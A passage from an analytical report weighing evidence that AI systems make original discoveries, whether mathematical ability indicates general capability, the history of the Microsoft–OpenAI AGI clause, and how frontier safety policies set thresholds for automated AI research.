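With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and coding tasks of the last kind, the agents would succeed at 52% of them. If monitoring grew to four-fifths of the tasks, the same agents would succeed at 68%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Comparing the same tasks in both months would remove this problem.

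Completing a task is also different from making an original contribution. A researcher who asks an agent to watch a training run has already decided what to train and why. In the September report, OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to research to communicating the findings, and high-level planning was a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. A decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes 10,000 lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning.

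OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are more informative. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

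Some evidence suggests that AI has made an original contribution to AI research, but it consists of employees' recollections, and outsiders can't examine the ideas. It also describes AI and people working together. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

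An agent can be worth more than an engineer without supplying many of the ideas. In one internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Engineering, social science and the humanities

In engineering, the clearest case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the models improve the best ones. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring test, but the improvement was new and Google put it to use.

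Some results that sound like engineering are not yet useful to engineers. The October release includes a method for multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers) in which the number of steps grows like *n*^2.25, where *n* is the width of the matrix. The previous record was about *n*^2.37. For matrices a million entries wide, the new method would take about five times fewer steps if the two methods were otherwise equal. But such methods have enormous overheads, and nobody had found a case where the new one was faster.

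The best-known examples in social science and the humanities are older and come from systems built for one purpose. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's photograph whether a judge would jail them. It detected facial features that earlier research had missed. Its predictions didn't show what those features were, so the economists had people compare altered photographs and name the differences, such as how well-groomed a person looked.

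In the humanities, three students used machine learning to detect ink in X-ray scans of a scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonized in 79 AD. Their work won the main prize of the Vesuvius Challenge in early 2024 and let scholars read more than 2,000 characters of a Greek text that nobody had seen since antiquity. The discovery is new and important to the field, but people built the detector and interpreted the text.

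Neither case is much evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026. The evidence for those models comes mainly from tests on assigned work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports record scores on legal assignments and on long projects in consulting, finance and design. The legal test, for example, requires a model to find the relevant facts in a set of documents and apply them to a detailed brief, which it could do perfectly without ever proposing a new legal theory.

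The evidence does not include a finding in history, economics or a similar field that a general-purpose model reached largely by itself and that specialists with no stake in the model confirmed as new, though such findings may exist. Mathematics gets far more attention from AI companies, probably in part because they can pose thousands of problems and have a computer check the answers. A computer cannot check a new historical interpretation this way, and specialists may argue about it for years. The lack of confirmed findings is therefore a reason not to credit a system with discoveries in these fields, but it is poor evidence that the system could not make them.

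### The record by field

The table lists the contribution with the strongest evidence in each field, which is not always the most important one. The mathematics entry, for example, is the unit distance result, because outsiders examined both the proof and the model's reasoning.

| Field | Best-attested contribution | Human part | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture (2026) | Chose the problem and improved the write-up | Outside mathematicians' own proof; Lean |
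| Theoretical computer science | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (2026) | None in finding the core algorithm, by Anthropic's account of its version | Lean; simpler proofs by other researchers |
| Theoretical physics | 49 of 50 new calculations in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) | Chose the questions and made them precise | Comparison with experts' answers |
| Biology: enzymes | CRISPR-like system of unknown function (2026) | In dispute | DNA database evidence |
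| Biology: proteins | Designs that bind to five targets (2026) | Set the task; specialized AI models also helped | Laboratory binding tests |
| AI research | Insights for GPT-6.2 Astra that a researcher credits to Codex (2026) | Supplied most of the core ideas | Researchers' own accounts |
| Engineering | AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centers (2025) | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring test | Use in practice |
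| Social science | Facial features that predict judges' decisions (2024) | Built the algorithm and named the features | Statistical tests |
| Humanities | Text of a carbonized scroll (2024) | Built the ink detector and read the text | Review by specialists in ancient texts |

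## Judging whether mathematical discovery shows generality

The best evidence that AI can make discoveries comes from mathematics. Success in one field satisfies the wording of OpenAI's Level 4, so a claim to that level doesn't require showing that the system can also make discoveries elsewhere. Google DeepMind's "Virtuoso AGI" requires 99th-percentile performance on most cognitive tasks, and nobody has tested a system on most of them. A record of mathematical discoveries could substitute for those tests if it reliably predicted performance on the other tasks.

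People make a similar inference about each other, and it is usually correct. Someone who proves deep theorems can probably also learn to program or follow a legal argument. Whether the inference is correct for an AI system depends largely on how the system became good at mathematics.

### The arguments on each side

OpenAI made the case for inferring generality from mathematical discovery when it announced the unit distance proof in May 2026. The proof came from a general-purpose model. A long proof works only if its reasoning is coherent from beginning to end, and this one applied algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane. OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge is also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine.

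These are good reasons to expect some ability elsewhere, but each has a limit. A general-purpose model may still be better at some uses than others, and mathematics may have been a large part of its training. Long arguments are common outside mathematics, but a biologist's argument also depends on claims that may turn out to be false, such as what a protein does in a living cell. Algebraic number theory and plane geometry are distant only by mathematicians' standards, since both consist of exact definitions and theorems.

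OpenAI's announcement describes mathematics as a clear test of reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Those features are also the main reason for doubt, because they make it unusually easy to train a model on mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. If a computer can check the answers, a company can reward millions of correct solutions without paying anyone to read them. Nobody has a comparably cheap way to reward good interpretations of historical documents such as medieval charters.

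According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, thinks that a task is easier to automate the more easily a computer can verify the result. This would explain why AI has improved more at programming and mathematics than at writing or consulting. If he is right, a system may be excellent at mathematics for a reason that does not apply to most other fields.

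Karpathy also coined the term "jagged intelligence". He contrasted AI with the human brain, in which many abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* gives an example. AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Those chatbots are now out of date, but few people would expect that mistake from someone who can solve olympiad problems.

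### Specialized systems that made discoveries

Some AI systems have made mathematical discoveries without being general. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, introduced in 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the usual method needs 64 multiplications and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. DeepMind turned the problem into a single-player game whose board was a three-dimensional array of numbers representing the whole calculation. Each move removed a piece that one multiplication could produce, and the aim was to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47 multiplications for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. It could not read text or work in another science.

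FunSearch, from 2023, used a language model to write short programs, which another program ran and scored. One problem was to find the largest possible set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest that mathematicians had found had 496. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, could improve much longer programs. It found both the scheduling rule for Google's data centers and a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

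AlphaEvolve was thus much broader than AlphaTensor, but it still needed people to supply a program that scored every candidate. Scoring works well in a search for a larger set or a shorter calculation, where a small improvement raises the score slightly, but not for most conjectures, because a partial proof usually has no score. The general-purpose models of 2026 proved theorems without such a program, so the older systems are only a partial precedent for them. The older systems do show that a mathematical discovery is not enough to establish generality.

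### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can test part of the inference by training a model only on mathematics and measuring how its other abilities change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They trained two versions on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions written by a larger model. The researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers.

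They then gave both versions 12 tests in three groups. The first group used competition mathematics problems. The second tested other kinds of reasoning, with questions on graduate-level science, programming, planning and medicine. The third required little reasoning and included conversation, following instructions and recognizing false statements. The table shows the average score in each group.

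| Tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 instead of 51.0, but their four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics apparently made the model better at everything, while supervised fine-tuning badly damaged its ability to do simple tasks. Huan and colleagues found a likely reason by comparing each version's words with those the original model would most likely have produced. When they asked for a resignation email, the version trained by reinforcement learning differed at 14 tokens and the version trained by supervised fine-tuning at 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a solution to a hard problem.

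They saw a similar pattern in 15 more models, all but one trained by other people. Fourteen of the 15 improved on other reasoning tests as well as on mathematics. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by imitation got worse, and five of the six trained by reinforcement learning got better.

#### How much of the gain is reasoning

Most of the average gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a test of planning, on which reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that test, the average gain falls from 21 points to about 10 for reinforcement learning, and from 15 to about 1 for supervised fine-tuning.

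The starting score of 10.7 is also suspicious. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the same original model and nearly the same problems, and the model scored 54.3 on ACPBench before any training. The two teams probably ran the test differently. A model that has not been trained to answer questions may give a correct answer in a form the grading software doesn't accept. Training on any subject can fix this, and the higher score then looks like better planning.

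This matters for the transferability index, the summary figure that Huan and colleagues use. They take the percentage improvement on each test, average it within each group, and divide the average for other reasoning by the average for mathematics. An index of 100 means the other reasoning tests improved as much, on average, as the mathematics tests. Their model's index was about 80. If its ACPBench score had improved by only 22%, as Cheng and colleagues found, the index would have been about 14.

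A third experiment has the same weakness. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and its average on 12 tests of general reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, its score rose from 9.2, about what guessing would give, to 45.7. It gained much less on two tests where it had started with reasonable scores, going from 40.1 to 43.6 on Chinese exam questions and from 34.7 to 34.8 on choosing flights that meet a customer's conditions. Some of the average gain therefore probably came from learning how to answer.

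#### The same training, a different model

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on the same mathematics problems. The table gives some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
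| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

On the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the tests. Gemma had gained much less in mathematics, so it had less to transfer. But even Qwen's results are less favorable than in the original experiment, where it improved slightly at following instructions.

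Cheng and colleagues explain this mixture with a mathematical model of how reinforcement learning changes a system's choice of strategy. In its simplest case, training removes the strategies that fail on the training problems and keeps the rest in the same proportions as before. Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of problems, checks cases on 30% and reasons by analogy on 20%, and only the first two earn rewards in mathematics. After training, it would use algebra 62.5% of the time, check cases 37.5% of the time and never use analogy. It would do better on a new task that requires checking cases but fail completely on one that requires analogy. Real training doesn't eliminate strategies this completely, but when the researchers compared Qwen's answers before and after training, the average number of different strategies per question had fallen from 3.24 to 2.66.

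A narrower range of strategies could be a particular problem for discovery, where one success in a thousand attempts may be enough. After training, Qwen solved 33% of one set of competition problems on a single attempt, up from 16%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 83%, down from 90%. However, on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Training on mathematics can therefore make rare successes in another field either more or less common.

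#### The best evidence for transfer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that training for longer produced much stronger transfer. They had Qwen3-14B-Base imitate 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little elsewhere, much as Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate science. The original model already scored reasonably well, so learning how to answer is a less likely explanation for the gains here.

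They also trained the model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The game involves almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, but the model's graduate science score rose to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures useful in any subject, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. This is good evidence for OpenAI's argument that skills from mathematics carry over to other sciences.

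The transfer depended on the model's size. Qwen3-8B-Base, a smaller model that received the same solutions, gained 1.9 points in programming, compared with 17.6 for the larger one. Today's leading models are probably far larger and could transfer much more if this trend continues, but a comparison between models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters is weak evidence that it will. Hou and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning transferred about as well as reinforcement learning when it was given as many sample solutions, including wrong ones, which suggests that the early experiments underestimated it.

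Other experiments give mixed results on how well mathematical training transfers to other fields. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found negligible transfer outside mathematics, and larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model trained to use software tools on mathematics problems also improved in physics, biology, business and philosophy. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small model on one field at a time and found that training in other fields was more likely to interfere with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles.

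The experiments suggest that mathematical training often helps with other problems that have definite answers, but the effect varies and can be negative. They don't test discovery, because every model was answering questions that someone had already solved. They also don't reproduce how companies train their leading models, which learn from many subjects at once. Such a model could be good at biology because its developer trained it on biology, even if nothing transferred from mathematics.

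### Scores that rise together

Comparing many finished models gives another kind of evidence. If the models that do best in mathematics also do best in other fields, a mathematics score could predict scores in those fields, whatever causes the link.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies a method from research on human intelligence to language models. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general factor behind this pattern *g*. Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This single factor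 explained 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical human tests.

Part of the 90% is there only because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each test, the factor still explained 77%, so models with unusually high mathematics scores for their release date tend to have high scores elsewhere. He also cites Ilić and Gignac's earlier analysis of 591 models, in which a general factor explained about 66%.

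The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to newer models. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four of the tests, leaving out graduate science.

| Period | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

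The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer sees signs of a second factor that separates deep reasoning from broad recall. This would fit the idea that companies had begun to improve models' mathematical ability faster than their other abilities, but four models are far too few to establish it. His statistical test also did not confirm a second factor in any period he could test.

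He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, because the average correlation between tests was −0.24 after he removed it. But most of that negative correlation comes from the removal itself, which means that a model above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests that count about equally, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Graduate science still had a correlation of 0.59 with competition mathematics, but −0.80 with school arithmetic. Models that did relatively well on the kind of mathematics closest to research therefore tended to do relatively well on science too, although this link was much weaker among the models of mid-2024 than among those of the year before.

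Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed its collection of benchmark scores in 2025 and also found one dominant general factor. It found a smaller second factor on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, because they were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ considerably in mathematics.

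Neither analysis covers work without an answer key. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that this undermines the idea of a general factor. The essay separates "objective intelligence", for problems with clear boundaries and verifiable solutions, from "subjective intelligence", for vague questions such as how to live a good life. It argues that researchers can only test the first, so correlations among their tests reveal nothing about the second. This is a fair criticism of what the tests cover, but the essay also claims that the two abilities are unrelated, which needs separate evidence.

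#### Scientific ideas

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure something more open-ended. It gave models 155 tasks in six sciences, such as proposing an experiment that could detect a new fundamental force. A model kept producing ideas until one was too similar to its earlier ideas or no longer made sense, and its score was the number of ideas it had produced. The paper compared the scores of 30 versions of 19 models with the same models' scores on a similar test of general creativity.

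The two scores had a correlation of 0.76, so differences in general creativity account for a little over half of the variation in scientific creativity. Individual models' performance varied by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in the physics of solids and liquids but worse in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Better models were also less consistent from question to question, and much of their higher average came from a few questions on which they produced a great many ideas.

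One result supports transfer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question when it answered immediately and 31 to 35 when it could reason first, so the long reasoning that helps models with mathematics also helped here. But the number of ideas is a poor measure of scientific creativity. Another AI model judged the ideas, an idea needed only 15 points out of 100 for coherence, and nobody tried any of the experiments. The models tested are also old, and the six sciences did not include mathematics.

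#### Why correlation does not establish transfer

Even a perfect correlation between mathematics and biology scores would not show that improving a model's mathematics improves its biology. Both scores depend on the model's size, the breadth of its training data and the amount its developer spent. Krakauer similarly notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which could make their scores correlate without any shared reasoning ability.

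This can be misleading. For example, a company might release models A, B and C, each larger than the last, then train C further on mathematics alone and call the result D.

| Model | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 75 |
| D | 95 | 70 |

The only step that isolates mathematics, from C to D, lowered the biology score, so the 0.93 correlation across the four models is weaker evidence than it looks that the two abilities go together. A prediction from the first three models would have put D's biology score at 90.

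The correlation is still useful for predicting how a new model will perform if it resembles the earlier ones. It becomes unreliable when a company puts unusual effort into one subject, which is a real possibility for mathematics in 2026. The correlation also comes from exam questions, and a research discovery is far outside the range of those tests.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

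Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI could keep producing new mathematical results while hardly improving at history or management. They consider AI a transformative technology, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how quickly it transforms society. That is a separate claim, since even a fully general system could spread slowly.

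The best reply is that the two kinds of task are less distinct than they seem. Much open-ended work has parts that someone can check. Experiments can test the predictions of a new theory in physics, or whether a newly designed protein binds to its target. Mathematical discovery also has an open-ended part, because a model looking for a proof has to judge which of many ideas deserve more work before there is a proof to check. In the unit distance case, the model made that judgment itself. Ren and colleagues also found that habits learned from checkable problems can carry over to other subjects, and more so in the stronger of the models they tested.

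This reply works well against the view that AI can never do open-ended research, but less well against the claim that there is now a large gap, because results in mathematics are much faster and cheaper to check than results in biology. If a computer takes a minute to check a proof and a laboratory takes a month to run an experiment, a company can reward a model about 43,000 times in mathematics for every reward in biology. The company can run many experiments at once, but each one costs money.

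The transfer experiments also used mostly tests with definite answers. Ren and colleagues included one test of open-ended responses to ordinary requests, which an AI model graded. Their original model scored 0.53. Training on full mathematical solutions with long reasoning raised the score to 1.42, while training on short versions with the reasoning removed raised it to 2.11. The long reasoning that had greatly improved results in science and programming therefore made the gain smaller on this test.

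Larger models will not necessarily close the gap. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 meters apart. The average spacing is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the longer stretches. Doubling the number of supports halves every stretch and makes the bridge safer, but that share stays at 80%. The comparison assumes that improvement is spread evenly. A company could do better by concentrating on a model's weakest subjects, if it had a way to train the model in them.

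A judge should therefore expect mathematical ability to carry over best to fields where answers can be checked quickly and with few resources. Programming and theoretical computer science are the clearest examples, followed by parts of physics and chemistry where simulations can test ideas. Mathematical ability is much weaker evidence of ability in fields where people disagree over what counts as a good answer.

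### How much a landmark proof should change the estimate

Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on this. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general, meaning that it can make discoveries in most fields. The system then produces a landmark proof. The judge thinks a general system would have had a 90% chance of doing so, and writes *q* for the chance that a system without that generality would have done so. The new probability that the system is general is:

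(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + *q* × 0.8)

In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 20 are general, and 18 of those 20 produce a landmark proof. The probability that a system with such a proof is general then depends on how many of the other 80 also produce one.

| Chance for a non-general system (*q*) | General systems with a proof | Other systems with a proof | Probability that a system with a proof is general |
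|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| 5% | 18 | 4 | 82% |

After seeing the same proof, the first judge is only slightly more confident than before that the system is general, while the second is nearly convinced. They differ only on how often a system can be excellent at mathematics without being general, not on the proof or on what general systems can do. The proof makes generality more likely than not only if *q* is below 22.5%.

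These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure *q* directly. In 2020 a low figure would have been reasonable for a landmark proof, since no AI system of any kind had come close to one. The evidence now favors a figure nearer 60% than 5%, because companies can train AI systems far more intensively on mathematics than on most subjects, the benefits to other subjects were uneven in the experiments, and the record of discoveries outside mathematics is much thinner. A judge who gives more weight to the results of Ren and colleagues could defend a lower figure.

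More proofs from the same system add little evidence of generality. A non-general system that has produced one landmark proof is evidently very good at mathematics and will probably produce another, so ten famous theorems are strong evidence of mathematical ability but not ten independent pieces of evidence for generality. If the chance of a second proof is 95% for a general system and 90% for a non-general one, a second proof raises the first judge's estimate that the system is general from 27% to 28%.

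A discovery in a distant field is much stronger evidence of generality. Suppose the first judge gives the system a serious research problem in biology, and thinks a general system has a 50% chance of making an important discovery and a non-general one has a 5% chance. Success would raise the judge's estimate that the system is general from 27% to 79%, and failure would lower it to 16%. The 16% figure applies only if the system really tried, with access to the data and experiments a biologist would need.

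## Tying contracts and safety rules to a level

Two companies need a yes or no answer about an AI system's level if their contract makes a payment depend on it. A company that has promised to add safeguards once its AI reaches a certain level also needs a yes or no answer. A probability, such as a 27% or a 79% chance that a system is general, is enough for someone who only wants an opinion about it.

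A contract or safety rule can rely on a level only if people agree in advance on a condition they can measure, who decides whether the system has met it, what happens then, and how someone can appeal. Google DeepMind's levels supply part of the measurable condition, and OpenAI's supply hardly any of it.

Suppose a drug company promises an AI supplier $50 million once the supplier's system reaches OpenAI's Level 4. The supplier could claim the money on the day they sign, since OpenAI's document describes Level 4 as "AI that can aid in invention" and chemists already use AI that way. The drug company would reply that it meant AI that makes inventions itself. The two companies could avoid this dispute by describing the result they want instead of naming a level. For example, the contract could require that the system propose a molecule that binds to one of ten listed targets, that a named laboratory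 confirm the binding, and that the system's logs show no person suggested the structure. The drug company would then pay within 30 days, and either side could ask a second laboratory to repeat the test.

The choice of judge matters because a company can gain or lose a great deal from the verdict. Under its old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early. Under its safety rules, it has to slow down and spend more once a model reaches a dangerous level, so it would gain by declaring that level late. An independent judge would help in both cases, but would have to watch for a premature declaration under the contract and a delayed one under the safety rules.

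### The AGI clause

For most of the time since Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in July 2019, reaching AGI would have ended important parts of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through OpenAI's announcements. In the first, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

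The consequence was clear and potentially worth billions of dollars, but the condition for triggering it was vague. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" without explaining how to measure the work. An AI might outperform people in jobs that account for 60% of all working hours but only 40% of all wages. Whether it met the requirement would depend on whether "most" referred to hours or wages. OpenAI also reserved the decision for its own board, although the company would benefit if the board decided that AGI had been reached.

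In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the two companies. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Accountants can measure profits, so this condition is much more exact than the charter's. But the agreement referred to the *ability* to generate them, so someone might have had to judge a forecast. The condition was also a poor test of AGI. A good but unremarkable chatbot could earn $100 billion if enough people paid for it, while a system that outperformed every human scientist might never do so if rivals sold an equally good one cheaply. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them what it had promised.

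The clause may also explain why OpenAI never published its paper on the five levels. WIRED reported in 2025 that the company's relationship with Microsoft was one reason for holding it back. This is plausible, because Microsoft could have used the published levels to challenge any declaration of AGI, asking which level the system had reached and why that level counted as AGI, a term deliberately left undefined in the paper. But WIRED relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI denied that it had withheld the paper to protect the partnership.

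In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to end Microsoft's rights with a premature announcement, and the 2030 date limited the harm a dispute over the research rights could do to either side. But the companies' announcement did not name the experts or give them a test to apply. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, so it could not correct a late declaration.

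The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

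Anyone can check whether a date has passed or a cap on payments has been reached. The companies had strong reasons to make a definition of AGI work and could afford excellent lawyers, yet after seven years they chose dates. This is fairly good evidence that a general level of AI is a bad basis for a payment. It isn't conclusive, because the new terms changed other things that the companies may have cared about more, such as Microsoft's exclusivity.

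### Thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies also attach safeguards to capabilities in published documents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calls these documents frontier safety policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023. The policies began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

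OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds that trigger safeguards based on particular dangerous abilities, not on a level of general capability. A system could therefore reach OpenAI's Level 4 by proving theorems and still not trigger any safeguard. AI research is the ability closest to Level 4. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, its other abilities, including dangerous ones, could grow faster than people can prepare for them.

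The table compares the thresholds for this ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Security levels 3 and 4 come from the research organization RAND's scale for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

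| Threshold | Condition | Evidence | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tests of research tasks, such as finding bugs in real experiments | Reduce the risk sufficiently before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Tests of the agent, or the pace of OpenAI's own progress | Reduce the risk sufficiently during development too |
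| Anthropic | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research | Anthropic's own assessment, with no fixed list of tests | Log and analyze all critical AI development, complete major security projects, test alignment and publish a risk report |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | AI has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Early-warning tests and data on Google's own progress | Security level 3 or other adequate security; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
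| Google DeepMind: automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same | Security level 4 or other adequate security; the same safety case |

#### How the conditions differ

The same system could cross one company's threshold and not another's. If a system's automated research made AI progress three times as fast for a year, the system would meet Anthropic's condition, which requires a doubling. It would probably also meet Google DeepMind's first condition, depending on what "substantially" means. It would not meet OpenAI's second condition for Critical, which requires progress five times as fast. The thresholds also differ on cost. A system that did a research team's work for three times the team's budget would be cheap enough for Anthropic's threshold but probably too expensive for Google DeepMind's.

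Anthropic gives the most exact definition of faster progress. If AI developers normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, from more computing power and better methods together, doubling the rate means achieving two years' improvement in one, which is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Anthropic compares the rate with the progress it would have expected and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

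Anthropic (2026) explained in April that an earlier version of this condition could be read as either doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These can differ a great deal, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to run.

Google DeepMind's wording is similarly ambiguous. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and AI would be able to automate one team much sooner. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold also applies only after AI *has* sped up progress, which may be late to start protecting the model. For earlier warning, the company sets alert thresholds, at which it examines how close a model is to the full threshold and prepares a response.

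#### Whether the evidence fits the condition

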